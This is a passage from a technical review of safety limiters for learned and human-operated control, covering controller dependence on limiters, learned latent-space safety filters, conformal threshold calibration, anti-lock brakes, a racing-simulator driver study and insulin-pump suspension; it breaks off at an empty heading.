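The drone that scored 214.1 with its limiter scored 31.2 without it. During training, pushing too far outward did little harm because the limiter turned the command into a safe one, and the correction penalty was too weak to stop the drone from learning to do this. With ten times the penalty, the return was the same with and without the limiter, although it varied much more from run to run without it. Every type of controller still broke limits when the limiter was off.

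Hamilton and colleagues call a controller *dependent* if it cannot behave safely and successfully without the limiter. In one set of two-dimensional docking tests, controllers that had trained with a limiter succeeded 92 percent of the time with it and 34 percent without it. Controllers that also lost points for each override succeeded 73 percent of the time with the limiter and 46 percent without it. In three dimensions, controllers trained with the same kind of limiter and penalty showed no dependence, succeeding in 89 percent of tests with the limiter and 92 percent without it. In a simple pendulum task, controllers became dependent only when the training data contained the limiter's corrections in place of the controller's own commands. Dependence also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

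A controller's training depends heavily on what the learning algorithm records after the limiter overrides a command. If the limiter replaces full throttle with braking and the algorithm records only that braking was fine, it gets no evidence that full throttle was a mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a simulated pendulum. Controllers trained on the replacement commands proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers trained on their own rejected commands, with a large penalty attached, proposed none. The second method also ended each training run after a rejected command, which may have contributed to the difference.

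Hamilton and colleagues' docking results support the same conclusion. When the algorithm recorded the limiter's corrections as if they were the controller's own commands, the controllers docked in 2 percent of tests, although controllers with the same limiter had previously docked in 92 percent.

Phan and colleagues used rejected commands to improve a controller after deployment as well. In early Simplex designs, the fallback stayed in control permanently once it took over. In Phan and colleagues' design, the neural network keeps proposing commands while the fallback is in control, and learns from simulations of what each proposal would have done. The network regains control once a simulation predicts no further override for some time, which also prevents rapid switching. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applies the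 same approach to a simulated electricity microgrid and reports that retraining prevented later violations by the network.

The optimality theorem assumes that the limiter stays on, and in that case a controller's dependence on it does no harm. But a limiter may have to shut down when a sensor fails, as the F-16 system does, and a dependent controller would then be at its most dangerous. People may also take more risks when they know a safety device is there, but unlike learned controllers, they aren't trained on millions of overrides.

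Hamilton and colleagues reach a different recommendation from Oh and colleagues because they allow for the limiter being shut down. They judged controllers mainly with the limiter off, and found that the most reliable method was to train without one and penalise violations. Oh and colleagues judged the controller and limiter together. A designer who expects the limiter to fail occasionally needs to test the controller both with and without it.

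### When no command is safe

A perfect limiter always has a safe command available. A robot that someone has just shoved towards a bystander may not. Zhang and colleagues designed FAITH for both situations. They train the limiter, a neural network, to minimise

(change to the command)² + λ × (predicted harm above the safety threshold).

If a safe command exists, the harm term can fall to zero, and the limiter searches for the smallest change that achieves this. If no safe command exists, a large λ pushes it towards the command with the least predicted harm. The controller trains through the limiter on task reward alone.

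One simulation tested the FAITH limiter on a humanoid robot with 29 joints. In a walking task, the robot had to keep every part of its body out of a protected region that stood for a person. Without a limiter, it stayed out in 80.4 percent of 4,096 runs. With FAITH, it stayed out in 99.95 percent, all but about two runs, and kept 97 percent of the original return. At that rate, a robot that made 500 such walks a day would enter the region about once every four days.

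A simpler limiter, which treated the robot as a single moving point, matched this safety rate but had 8 percent less return. At a more permissive setting, it had nearly the same return as FAITH and was safe in 99.71 percent of runs, with about 12 failures. The simpler limiter was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its walking controller had trained without that limiter.

In a harder task, each run began with a push. The robot stayed out of the region in 21.5 percent of runs without a limiter, 84.5 percent with the simpler limiter and 85.5 percent with FAITH. The simpler limiter's return was considerably higher than FAITH's. FAITH sometimes made the robot fall away from the person instead of trying to stay upright. In runs where every method failed, the deepest intrusion averaged 7 percent less with FAITH than with the best alternative, a small difference given how much individual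 runs varied.

FAITH has no formal guarantee, and its safety depends on λ. In a simple test in which the reward pulled an object out of its permitted range, the usual λ kept every run safe when safety was possible. With λ at a quarter of that value, almost every run was unsafe. If a designer set λ too low, the limiter would still run normally but would prevent almost no violations.

### From the simulator to the machine

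In the Safety Gymnasium tests, the rollout-based limiter had to predict how the robot would move. The benchmark provides no equations of motion, so the limiter presumably used the same simulator that moved the robot. If so, its predictions had no model error, unlike those of any limiter on a real machine.

In their drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a maximum prediction error of 0.02 in simulation and 0.13 on the real drone. Because the real measurements included many outliers, they designed the real drone's limiter for errors of up to 0.05, the mean error plus three standard deviations, instead of the maximum. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover errors above 0.05, although the researchers had already measured some.

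Zhang and colleagues also ran their controller on a real humanoid, using boxes to represent a person. The robot recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a stronger one. They gave no failure rates for these demonstrations and did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delays. Their simulations counted any entry into the protected region as a failure and did not model how badly the robot would injure someone.

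Researchers also choose how often hazards occur in a simulation. In the push test, every run starts with a shove, so failures are common enough to compare methods. But the cost model requires the number of hazards per hour and the share the controller would handle alone. Estimates of how often and how hard people will shove a humanoid robot at work have to come from records of real use.

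## Experiments with learned safety signals

A monitor can learn about spills from an open bag of sweets if people label enough pictures, which anyone can do by checking whether there are sweets on the table. Labeled pictures are useful here because no sensor measures how close the bag is to spilling, and nobody has reliable equations for how a soft bag and its contents move together.

### From labelled pictures to a safety value

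Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a limiter this way for a Franka Research 3 robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. One camera sat on the arm's wrist and another watched the scene. They built the limiter in five steps:

1. **Examples.** They recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag cleanly and 150 in which it spilled sweets. They labelled the images that showed a spill.
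2. **World model.** One network, the *encoder*, compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called a *latent*. Another network predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's command.
3. **Failure classifier.** A small network gives each latent *z* a number ℓ(*z*). Training pushes this number above zero for images without a spill and below zero for images with one.
4. **Safety value.** The value of a latent is *V*(*z*) = min { ℓ(*z*), max over commands of *V*(predicted next latent) }.
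5. **Threshold.** Fifteen times a second, the limiter predicts the latent that the operator's command would lead to. It passes the command if the value there is above 0.3. Otherwise it applies the fallback, a policy trained to keep the value as high as possible.

The formula in step 4 is the same reachability calculation, with a classifier in place of the measured margin and a world model in place of the equations of motion. A latent contains far too many numbers for a grid, so reinforcement learning estimates the values. Because it trains on the world model's predictions, this stage causes no further real spills.

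The classifier alone would react too late. In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks lay flat. The safety value was negative by step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 starting positions, the limiter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 percent and raised successful lifts from 64 to 80 percent.

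The researchers compared it with a limiter that used an estimated probability of failure, and that limiter's threshold was hard to set. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 cut topplings only from 28 to 22 percent, but raised the share of unfinished runs from 4 to 70 percent.

For the tests on the real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. With neither the seal nor the limiter, the controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs and often lost about 85 percent of them. With the limiter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but 15 runs are too few to measure its size well. The researchers also tested a controller that had learned a good grip. It dropped one sweet in 15 runs with the limiter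 and one without it, so the limiter did not interfere with its performance.

The limiter was trained only on red Skittles bags. It still prevented spills from green and purple ones, and from a red one on a black tablecloth, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the world model had no data on how the M&M's bags move.

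A fallback trained on images can be nearly as accurate as one trained on exact positions. In a simulation of a car avoiding an obstacle, the researchers could calculate the true safe set, and they picked 250 starting states from which escape was possible. The fallback trained on images kept the car safe in 240 of these cases, and one trained on the car's exact position did so in 246.

### Unfamiliar states

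A world model can be badly wrong about anything missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that drove into a region that no training run had entered. In the predicted images, the car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A limiter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive on.

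Their remedy is to treat unfamiliarity as a failure in its own right. They train several small networks, each with different random starting weights, to predict the next latent. The networks tend to agree where training data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. The classifier's number in the safety value then gives way to

min { ℓ(*z*), κ × (ε − disagreement) },

where κ is a positive constant and ε is the most disagreement the limiter tolerates. This is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the networks disagree too much. Because the safety value looks ahead, the limiter can turn back before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state.

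The measure of disagreement leaves out randomness that the networks have learned to expect, such as the randomness of a die roll.

Seo and colleagues also tested the method on the same model of robot arm in a game of Jenga, where the arm had to pull a block out of a tower and place it on top. Their 720 training runs, including 90 failures, could not cover every way a tower can fall. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of commands that had brought the tower down. The tower still fell in 82 percent of the replays with a limiter based only on the labelled failures, compared with 8 percent with a limiter that also avoided unfamiliar states. Because all 50 sequences were dangerous, the comparison does not measure the false-alarm rate.

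A simulated task shows the downside more clearly. A robot had to remove the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The figures come from 1,000 random starting positions.

| What the limiter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limiter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
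| Labelled failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, but counting expected randomness as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Unfamiliar states only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |

Avoiding unfamiliar states as well as labelled failures cut the failure rate by a third, but the limiter overrode the controller on five times as many steps. Counting expected randomness as unfamiliar reduced failures slightly further but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

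#### Training without failure examples

The limiter in the last row of the table was trained on 1,500 successful runs and no failures, so it could only avoid whatever looked different from success. This approach is attractive when failures are expensive or dangerous to stage, but here it worked little better than using labelled failures alone. The comparison is not quite fair, because the other limiters were trained on 3,000 runs.

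Results were better in the car simulation, where the researchers varied the number of failure examples. They started with 1,000 runs by an expert who always avoided the obstacle, then added runs with random steering, a few of which hit the obstacle. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states. Random guessing scores 50 percent on this measure.

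| Random runs added | Labelled failures only | With unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

Unfamiliarity was therefore most useful when failure examples were scarce, and made no difference once there were plenty.

Unfamiliar states can also be safe. In the car simulation, leaving the map was harmless but absent from the training data, so the limiter would have treated the map's edge as an obstacle. To avoid this, the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the unfamiliarity penalty outside the map. A designer without that information has to accept the false alarms or collect more data. The limiter can also miss a danger because, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge, the world model's predictions can be wrong even in familiar states, where the networks may all make the same wrong prediction.

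### Hazards that the sensors barely show

More data does not help if the sensors cannot detect the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a Franka arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The limiter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. A thermal camera shows the wax's temperature, while an ordinary camera shows only some of the melting. A limiter trained with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one trained with only the ordinary camera did so in 3.

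The researchers propose a way to detect this problem before a robot is put to use. Let *H*(*Y*) be the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) the uncertainty that remains after seeing an image *X*. The share of the uncertainty that the image removes is

(*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)) / *H*(*Y*),

which is 0 for a useless image and 1 for one that settles the question. They estimated it at 0.22 for ordinary images and 0.80 for thermal ones. Plain accuracy would have hidden much of this gap. A simple classifier using the ordinary images was right 87 percent of the time, mainly because most images showed safe wax, and its balanced accuracy was only 63 percent.

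A thermal camera may be too expensive to put on every robot, so the researchers also tried using one only during training. The world model received ordinary images but was trained to predict the thermal images as well. After this training, the limiter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera.

The limiter trained on thermal images but running without them still timed its interventions poorly. The researchers counted wax as overheated when its average brightness in the thermal image exceeded 0.75. The limiter with a thermal camera stepped in at 0.70 on average, with little variation. The one without stepped in at 0.52, and its timing varied widely between trials. It had learned from the thermal images that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not determine from an ordinary image when to lift it.

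### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

A learned monitor gives each command a danger score, and a threshold determines which scores are too high. *Conformal calibration* sets this threshold using examples the monitor was not trained on, and bounds the miss rate without assuming that the scores are accurate.

Suppose engineers have 99 held-out hazards (commands known to be dangerous) and want the limiter to accept a new hazard with a probability δ of at most 2 percent. They score all 99 and set the limiter to refuse any command that scores at least as high as the second-lowest. A new hazard's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the resulting 100 scores. The limiter accepts the new hazard only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 100.

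With *n* held-out hazards, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is δ(*n* + 1) rounded down. Since *k* must be at least 1, a 2 percent guarantee (δ = 0.02) needs at least 49 hazards.

The argument depends on the new hazard being equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. It holds if the old hazards and the new one are independent draws from the same conditions, and if nobody adjusted the monitor after looking at the calibration scores. Neighbouring images from one run are not independent, so researchers often take one hazard per run. A new controller, a different room or a worn gripper can break the assumption.

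The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 50 hazards and a target miss rate of 12 percent, the true rate for one set could easily be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent.

The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. A monitor with random scores would meet a 2 percent bound by refusing about 98 percent of all commands.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how a weak signal leads to false alarms. The Franka arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. Camera images can show a spill, but not whether the bottle is full beforehand. A touch sensor on the gripper provides some of that information. Before calibration, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With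 the touch sensor, this happened only once in 50 runs.

The researchers used 50 spills to calibrate both limiters to a 12 percent miss rate. At that rate, the camera-only limiter had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2 percent or more, while the limiter with touch sensing could allow movements with a predicted probability of up to 24 percent.

| | Full bottle: pours allowed (misses) | Empty bottle: pours allowed |
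|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Camera and touch | 7 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Both limiters missed 14 percent of the dangerous pours, close to the target. But the camera-only limiter blocked 82 percent of the harmless pours, about twice as many as the limiter with touch.

In the Jenga experiment, Seo and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 30 held-out familiar runs because they had no examples of unfamiliar states. With this threshold, at least 90 percent of new familiar runs should have at least 90 percent of their steps below it. This limits false alarms but puts no bound on missed unfamiliar states.

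#### Learning from a person who says stop

Sometimes the only definition of danger is a person's opinion. People differ, for example, in how fast they will let a drone fly near them. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot, often in simulation, and stops any run that looks unsafe. The system stores the state where each stopped run ended, then warns whenever the robot comes within a distance *r* of a stored state.

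Conformal calibration sets *r*. A new unsafe state from the same source is interchangeable with the stored ones, so the distance to its nearest neighbour is equally likely to have any rank among all such distances. Feldman and colleagues prove that a single value of *r* can be calculated in advance from the stored states without holding any back. This matters because there may be very few stored states, perhaps 25. With 25, the lowest miss rate that the ranking argument can guarantee is 1 in 26, or about 4 percent.

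The miss guarantee holds for any distance measure the designer chooses, including distance between latents. A poor choice only enlarges the region that triggers warnings. If the person stops runs early, the monitor will also warn early.

Feldman and colleagues used people's labels on videos to predict when a camera-guided quadcopter would fail to fly through a gate. They also turned this kind of warning into a limiter that steers towards states from earlier safe flights, and report that it made another quadcopter controller safer in 30 real flights across six navigation tasks. The guarantee on missed failures applies to the controller that people watched. Once a fallback changes the flight path, the remaining failures may occur where people never saw one.

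### How cautious a latent forces a limiter to be

An encoder trained to predict what happens next may discard details that matter only for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes information sufficient for a task from information sufficient for safety. If the encoder drops an obstacle from the latent, the monitor may be unable to distinguish a safe command from a dangerous one, and would then have to accept both or refuse both.

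*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much unnecessary refusal this causes. It sorts recorded commands with known outcomes into *cells*, each containing similar commands given in situations with similar latents. The *overlap* is the share of safe commands whose cell also contains a hazard.

Suppose 100 safe commands and 20 hazards fall into three cells:

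| Cell | Safe commands | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 5 |
| C | 15 | 15 |

The overlap is 45 percent, the share of safe commands in cells B and C. To accept none of the recorded hazards, a limiter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe commands in it. It therefore refuses at least 45 percent of the safe commands. A limiter that accepts A and refuses B and C refuses exactly 45 percent, so the bound can't be improved. The same reasoning works for any number of cells.

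The bound depends on the size of the cells. If each cell held a single command, the overlap would be zero for every latent. A trained classifier can also treat commands in the same cell differently, so it may refuse fewer safe commands than the overlap suggests. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents sorted into the same number of cells, but it doesn't predict how often a finished limiter will refuse commands.

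#### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated U-shaped maze. A planner pushed a ball towards a goal, and a single block stood in a different place each time. The encoders received two small camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images showed the block. Each command consisted of five pushes, and the fallback was to brake. A command was a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while it braked afterwards.

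The designs differ in how they use the safety labels:

- The **planner's latent** comes from a world model trained without any safety labels. Only the classifier on top of it learns from them.
- The **jointly trained latent** comes from a world model that also had to predict the labels during its training.
- The **separate safety latent** comes from a second encoder trained on the labels alone. The planner keeps its own world model.

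The researchers trained the same kind of small classifier on each latent. To set the thresholds, they took one hazard from each of 598 held-out runs. With δ at 0.02, each threshold was the 11th-lowest score.

| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe commands refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
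| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

All three limiters met the target miss rate of 2 percent to within sampling error, but the one with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe commands as the others. Its advantage was larger at stricter targets and disappeared when the permitted miss rate was 20 percent.

The refusals depend on the classifier as well as the latent. When the same kind of classifier received the exact positions of the ball and the block, it refused 26 percent of safe commands, more than it did with the separate safety latent. The exact positions contain all the information the classifier needs, but apparently in a form that is harder for it to use.

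The researchers then ran the planner with each limiter in 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of them, and the shares of goals reached are calculated over those 109.

| Limiter | Goals reached | Wall collisions | Block collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety latent | 72% | 6% | 1% |
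| Exact positions | 74% | 3% | 0% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a limiter, and the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from 48 to 7 percent. The other two learned designs had even fewer collisions, but they blocked so many actions that the ball often got stuck. The comparison isn't exact, because in this test the separate encoder used a different classifier that was trained together with it.

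The 2 percent guarantee does not apply to these runs because the calibration hazards came from random pushes, while a planner chooses its pushes to reach a goal. Even if the guarantee did apply, it would cover each hazard separately, so the risk would build up over an episode with several hazards.

### A blind spot behind a good average

The limiter on the planner's latent accepted fewer than 2 percent of all hazards, as promised, but more than 15 percent of those caused by the block. The overall rate could still be low because most hazards came from the walls. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 hazards involve the block, a limiter that accepts 15 of those and 3 of the other 900 accepts 1.8 percent overall.

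Mootz and colleagues tested whether each latent contained the block by building 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball, ball speed and command, but the block's position differed, which made the command dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The limiter on the planner's latent never distinguished the two scenes. It rejected the command in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The block was plainly visible in the camera images, but the encoder had left it out of the latent. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little, as the limiter then distinguished the scenes in 10 percent of pairs, compared with 86 percent when it used the separate encoder.

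A second encoder worked here because the images contained the missing information. It would not have helped with the wax, since an ordinary image barely shows how hot the wax is.

A limiter can therefore meet an average guarantee and still have a blind spot, which can cause more misses in a new environment even if the limiter stays the same. If the invented limiter with 18 misses moved to a maze where the block caused half of all hazards, its overall miss rate would rise from 1.8 to nearly 8 percent. This would not contradict the guarantee, which covers only hazards exchangeable with the old ones, but an engineer who had looked only at the original 1.8 percent would have had no warning.

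Engineers could calibrate separately for each kind of hazard. If the latent omits the block, a 2 percent bound on block hazards would probably make the limiter refuse far more safe commands, which would at least reveal the problem. But this works only for kinds of hazard that someone has thought to label.

These results come from one simulated maze and one type of world model. The researchers trained the planner's latent and the jointly trained latent once each, so another training run might retain more or less of the block. The experiment shows that a calibrated limiter can have this kind of blind spot, but it provides no estimate of how common such blind spots are.

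A more cautious approach uses learned signals only to rank commands, not to approve them. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a world model to score several candidate commands for progress and risk. A fixed check based on the robot's geometry, joint limits and braking distance removes every candidate that breaks a rule. A confident but mistaken score can therefore lead to a poor command, but never to a forbidden one.

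In 600 simulated episodes, combining the fixed check with the learned score raised the success rate by 7 percentage points over the fixed check alone and cut the rate of missed collisions from 21 to 14 percent. All three researchers work for the robotics company that developed the system. The fixed check can enforce only rules that an engineer has written down, so preventing the robot from spilling a bag of sweets would still depend on the learned score.

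## Trials with people at the controls

Experiments have compared capable people with and without an override in three tasks: braking a car, racing in a simulator and managing diabetes with an insulin pump.

### Anti-lock brakes

On a hard road, a tyre grips best when it turns slightly more slowly than the car's speed requires. Engineers call the difference *slip*. If the car travels at 20 metres per second and the tyre's surface moves at 17, the slip is 15 percent. If the driver brakes too hard, the wheel locks and stops turning while the car slides on. A locked tyre usually grips less, and a car with locked front wheels can't steer.

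An anti-lock system prevents this with a repeating cycle:

1. A sensor measures how fast the wheel is turning.
2. If the wheel is slowing so quickly that it is about to lock, a valve releases some of the pressure in its brake line.
3. The wheel speeds up and regains its grip.
4. The system reapplies the pressure until the wheel is about to lock again.

The cycle repeats several times a second for as long as the driver presses too hard. During gentle braking, the system does nothing.

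How much antilock brakes can shorten a stop depends on the road surface. Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott (1999), in *A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation*, tested one wet, sealed surface with a nominal friction coefficient of 0.30 at best grip and 0.10 when sliding. From 64 kilometres per hour, a car would stop there in 54 metres with perfect braking and 161 metres when sliding. On dry concrete, with coefficients of 0.90 and 0.75, a sliding stop would be only a fifth longer than a perfect one.

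The tests were part of a research programme at NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. One professional driver with 17 years' experience made every stop, in nine vehicles. With the anti-lock system on, the driver stamped on the pedal. With it off, the driver either stamped or made a "best effort", adjusting the pressure to stop as quickly as possible without losing control. The researchers allowed six best-effort attempts but three with the anti-lock system, and compared the shortest stop from each set, which favoured the driver over the system.

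| Surface | Method with the system off | Effect of anti-lock brakes on stopping distance, light load | Same, full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete | Best effort | 9.8% shorter | 12.7% shorter |
| Wet polished concrete | Best effort | 16.7% shorter | 23.1% shorter |
| Wet asphalt | Best effort | 11.4% shorter | 17.2% shorter |
| Dry asphalt curve | Best effort | 11.9% shorter | 19.5% shorter |
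| Wet sealed curve | Best effort | 18.9% shorter | 32.4% shorter |
| Grass | Stamping | 7.1% longer | 6.9% shorter |
| Loose gravel | Stamping | 30.0% longer | 24.6% longer |

On paved surfaces, stamping on the brake pedal with the anti-lock system on usually beat an expert driver's best effort with it off. One likely reason is that the driver has one pedal for all four wheels and has to ease off when the first wheel starts to lock. The anti-lock systems controlled each front wheel separately, and in four of the vehicles each rear wheel too.

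The anti-lock system also needed no practice. After the researchers resurfaced a slippery test strip, the driver's best efforts in the next vehicle were much worse than the anti-lock system's results. The gap was smaller in the vehicle after that, which Forkenbrock and colleagues attribute to the driver getting used to the new surface.

Drivers sometimes stopped in a shorter distance without the anti-lock system. The largest difference was on the dry curve, where one vehicle, when lightly loaded, needed 22.5 percent more distance to stop with the system than without it. If the driver braked hard while cornering, the system released the pressure in every brake line and kept it low for the first few seconds. This was the only vehicle whose system also measured sideways acceleration, but the researchers did not establish whether that caused the problem.

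#### Where the fixed rule does worse

On loose gravel, every vehicle stopped sooner with its wheels locked, and anti-lock brakes lengthened the stop by 27.2 percent on average. A locked tyre ploughs into the gravel, which slows the car more than a rolling tyre can. The monitor measures wheel speed accurately, but a locked wheel is only a proxy for the real danger, which is failing to stop or steer in time.

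Engineers could let the wheels slip more before the system releases brake pressure, but Forkenbrock and colleagues point out that this would weaken the driver's ability to steer while braking, one of the main reasons for having the system. The system could switch rules on gravel, but it would then depend on recognising gravel correctly.

Stopping distance can also be misleading. On a lane with good grip on one side and very little on the other, two vehicles stopped sooner with the system off and the pedal fully down, but both slid nearly 3 metres out of the 3.7-metre-wide lane. With the system on, the driver easily kept all nine vehicles in the lane.

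Being able to steer also creates a hazard. In another test, the driver braked hard while changing lanes onto a partly slippery surface. Five vehicles went out of control on at least one run, even with anti-lock brakes. The limiter had worked correctly, but it let the driver steer onto the slippery part. With locked wheels, the vehicles would have slid straight ahead and never reached it.

### One monitor, two ways to intervene

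*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) gave two limiters the same monitor to separate how a limiter intervenes from how well it detects danger, which a braking test can't easily do. Using a steering wheel and pedals, 83 volunteers drove a powerful BMW around the Silverstone circuit in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa, with one slower opponent to overtake.

The monitor was a neural network trained for three weeks in the same simulator. It estimated the reachability value *V*(*x*), the smallest future margin under the best possible driving. The margin was the distance to the track's edge or the nearest car, whichever was closer. *Q*(*x*, *u*) was the same value if the driver first issued command *u*.

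The researchers formed three groups:

- **No limiter** (25 people).
- **Abrupt limiter** (29 people). The driver had full control while *V*(*x*) was above zero. When it reached zero, a trained fallback took over the steering, throttle and brakes completely.
- **Smooth limiter** (29 people). Thirty times a second, the limiter looked for the smallest correction that satisfied the barrier condition *Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0.7 × *V*(*x*).

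Suppose *V* is 2 metres and the driver's command would reduce it to 1 metre. The abrupt limiter allows the command because the car can still be saved. The smooth limiter requires *V* to be at least 1.4 metres, so it mixes in some of the fallback's steering and braking until the command meets that condition. It searched only these mixtures. When the researchers let it search all possible commands, errors in the learned value made the results less safe.

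Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with the assistance, if any, assigned to their group, and another five without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told everyone that they might get AI assistance. The group without a limiter therefore controlled for both practice and the belief that help was available. The researchers balanced the groups by self-reported experience, and the average participant had driven a car but never raced.

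#### Crashes and opinions

The researchers called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time.

| Outcome in the middle session | Smooth limiter compared with none | Smooth limiter compared with abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute (leaving the track or hitting the opponent) | Significantly fewer | Fewer, not significant |
| Collisions alone | Fewer, not significant | Fewer, not significant |
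| Sense of control | No significant difference | Significantly stronger |
| Smoothness, as measured and as felt | No significant difference | Significantly better |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Lap time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Drivers with the smooth limiter hardly ever failed, but most of the improvement came from staying on the track. Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons why collisions fell less clearly. The monitor had not trained against an opponent trying to cause a crash, because a monitor trained that way would have made overtaking impossible. Unassisted drivers also tended to overtake too fast and run off the track, which ended the attempt before they could hit another car.

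Drivers felt more in control with the smooth limiter than with the abrupt one, even though it intervened during more of the driving time (30.3 percent, compared with 19.7 percent). It changed their commands by an average of 0.184, compared with 0.305 for the abrupt limiter, on a scale where full left to full right steering is 2. Drivers with the abrupt limiter felt less in control in the second session than in the first. Ranking the two limiters by how often they intervened would therefore have given the wrong order for drivers' sense of control.

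The evidence that the smooth limiter doesn't reduce control or comfort is weaker than the evidence that it is better than the abrupt one. The unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for both control and comfort, and the researchers base their claim of no reduction on the difference not being statistically significant. With groups this small, a study is more likely to miss a real difference of half a standard deviation than to detect it.

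Some ratings were more reliable than others. The researchers asked about each topic twice, once positively and once negatively, to check that the answers agreed. Agreement was acceptable or nearly so for confidence, control, smoothness and satisfaction, but very poor for predictability. The finding that drivers rated the abrupt limiter less predictable than no assistance is therefore not very reliable. The simulator didn't move, so drivers judged smoothness from what they saw and felt through the wheel.

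#### Was it the size or the timing?

Both limiters used the same learned value, so a better monitor can't explain why drivers preferred the smooth one. But the smooth limiter both made smaller changes and began earlier. If the 0.7 in its rule were zero, it would wait until the driver's command was about to make failure unavoidable, then change the command as little as possible. Testing a group of drivers with that version would have separated the two effects, but the researchers tried it only with an automated driver.

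The abrupt limiter was also at some disadvantage. Its fallback had trained without a reward for smoothness, while the researchers had chosen the value of 0.7 because it felt good when they drove with it. A gentler fallback might have narrowed the gap.

### Pumps that stop insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, and many wear a pump that delivers it continuously. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can lead to seizures or a coma. At night, the wearer may sleep through the low-glucose alarm.

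*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports ASPIRE In-Home, a trial of a simple limiter. When a glucose sensor read 70 milligrams per decilitre or less, the pump stopped insulin for up to two hours. The researchers randomly assigned 247 people to a pump with or without this feature, and both groups wore the same type of sensor for three months. The participants were experienced operators who had had diabetes for 27 years on average. All had recorded at least two night-time glucose lows in a two-week run-in.

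People had 1.5 night-time glucose lows a week with the limiter and 2.2 without it. The combined depth and duration of each low fell by 37.5 percent on average. The largest reduction was in the most dangerous readings, with 57 percent fewer night-time readings below 50 mg/dL. The trial counted a low only if it lasted more than 20 minutes and the wearer did nothing with the pump, so these results apply to periods when the operator wasn't acting.

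Four people in the control group had severe low blood sugar that caused a coma or seizure or needed medical help, and nobody with the limiter did. If the limiter made no difference, all four would still fall in the control group about 7 percent of the time. The limiter might not have prevented all four cases, because two began in the evening, when using it was optional, and in a third the sensor never read below 76.

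#### The price in high glucose

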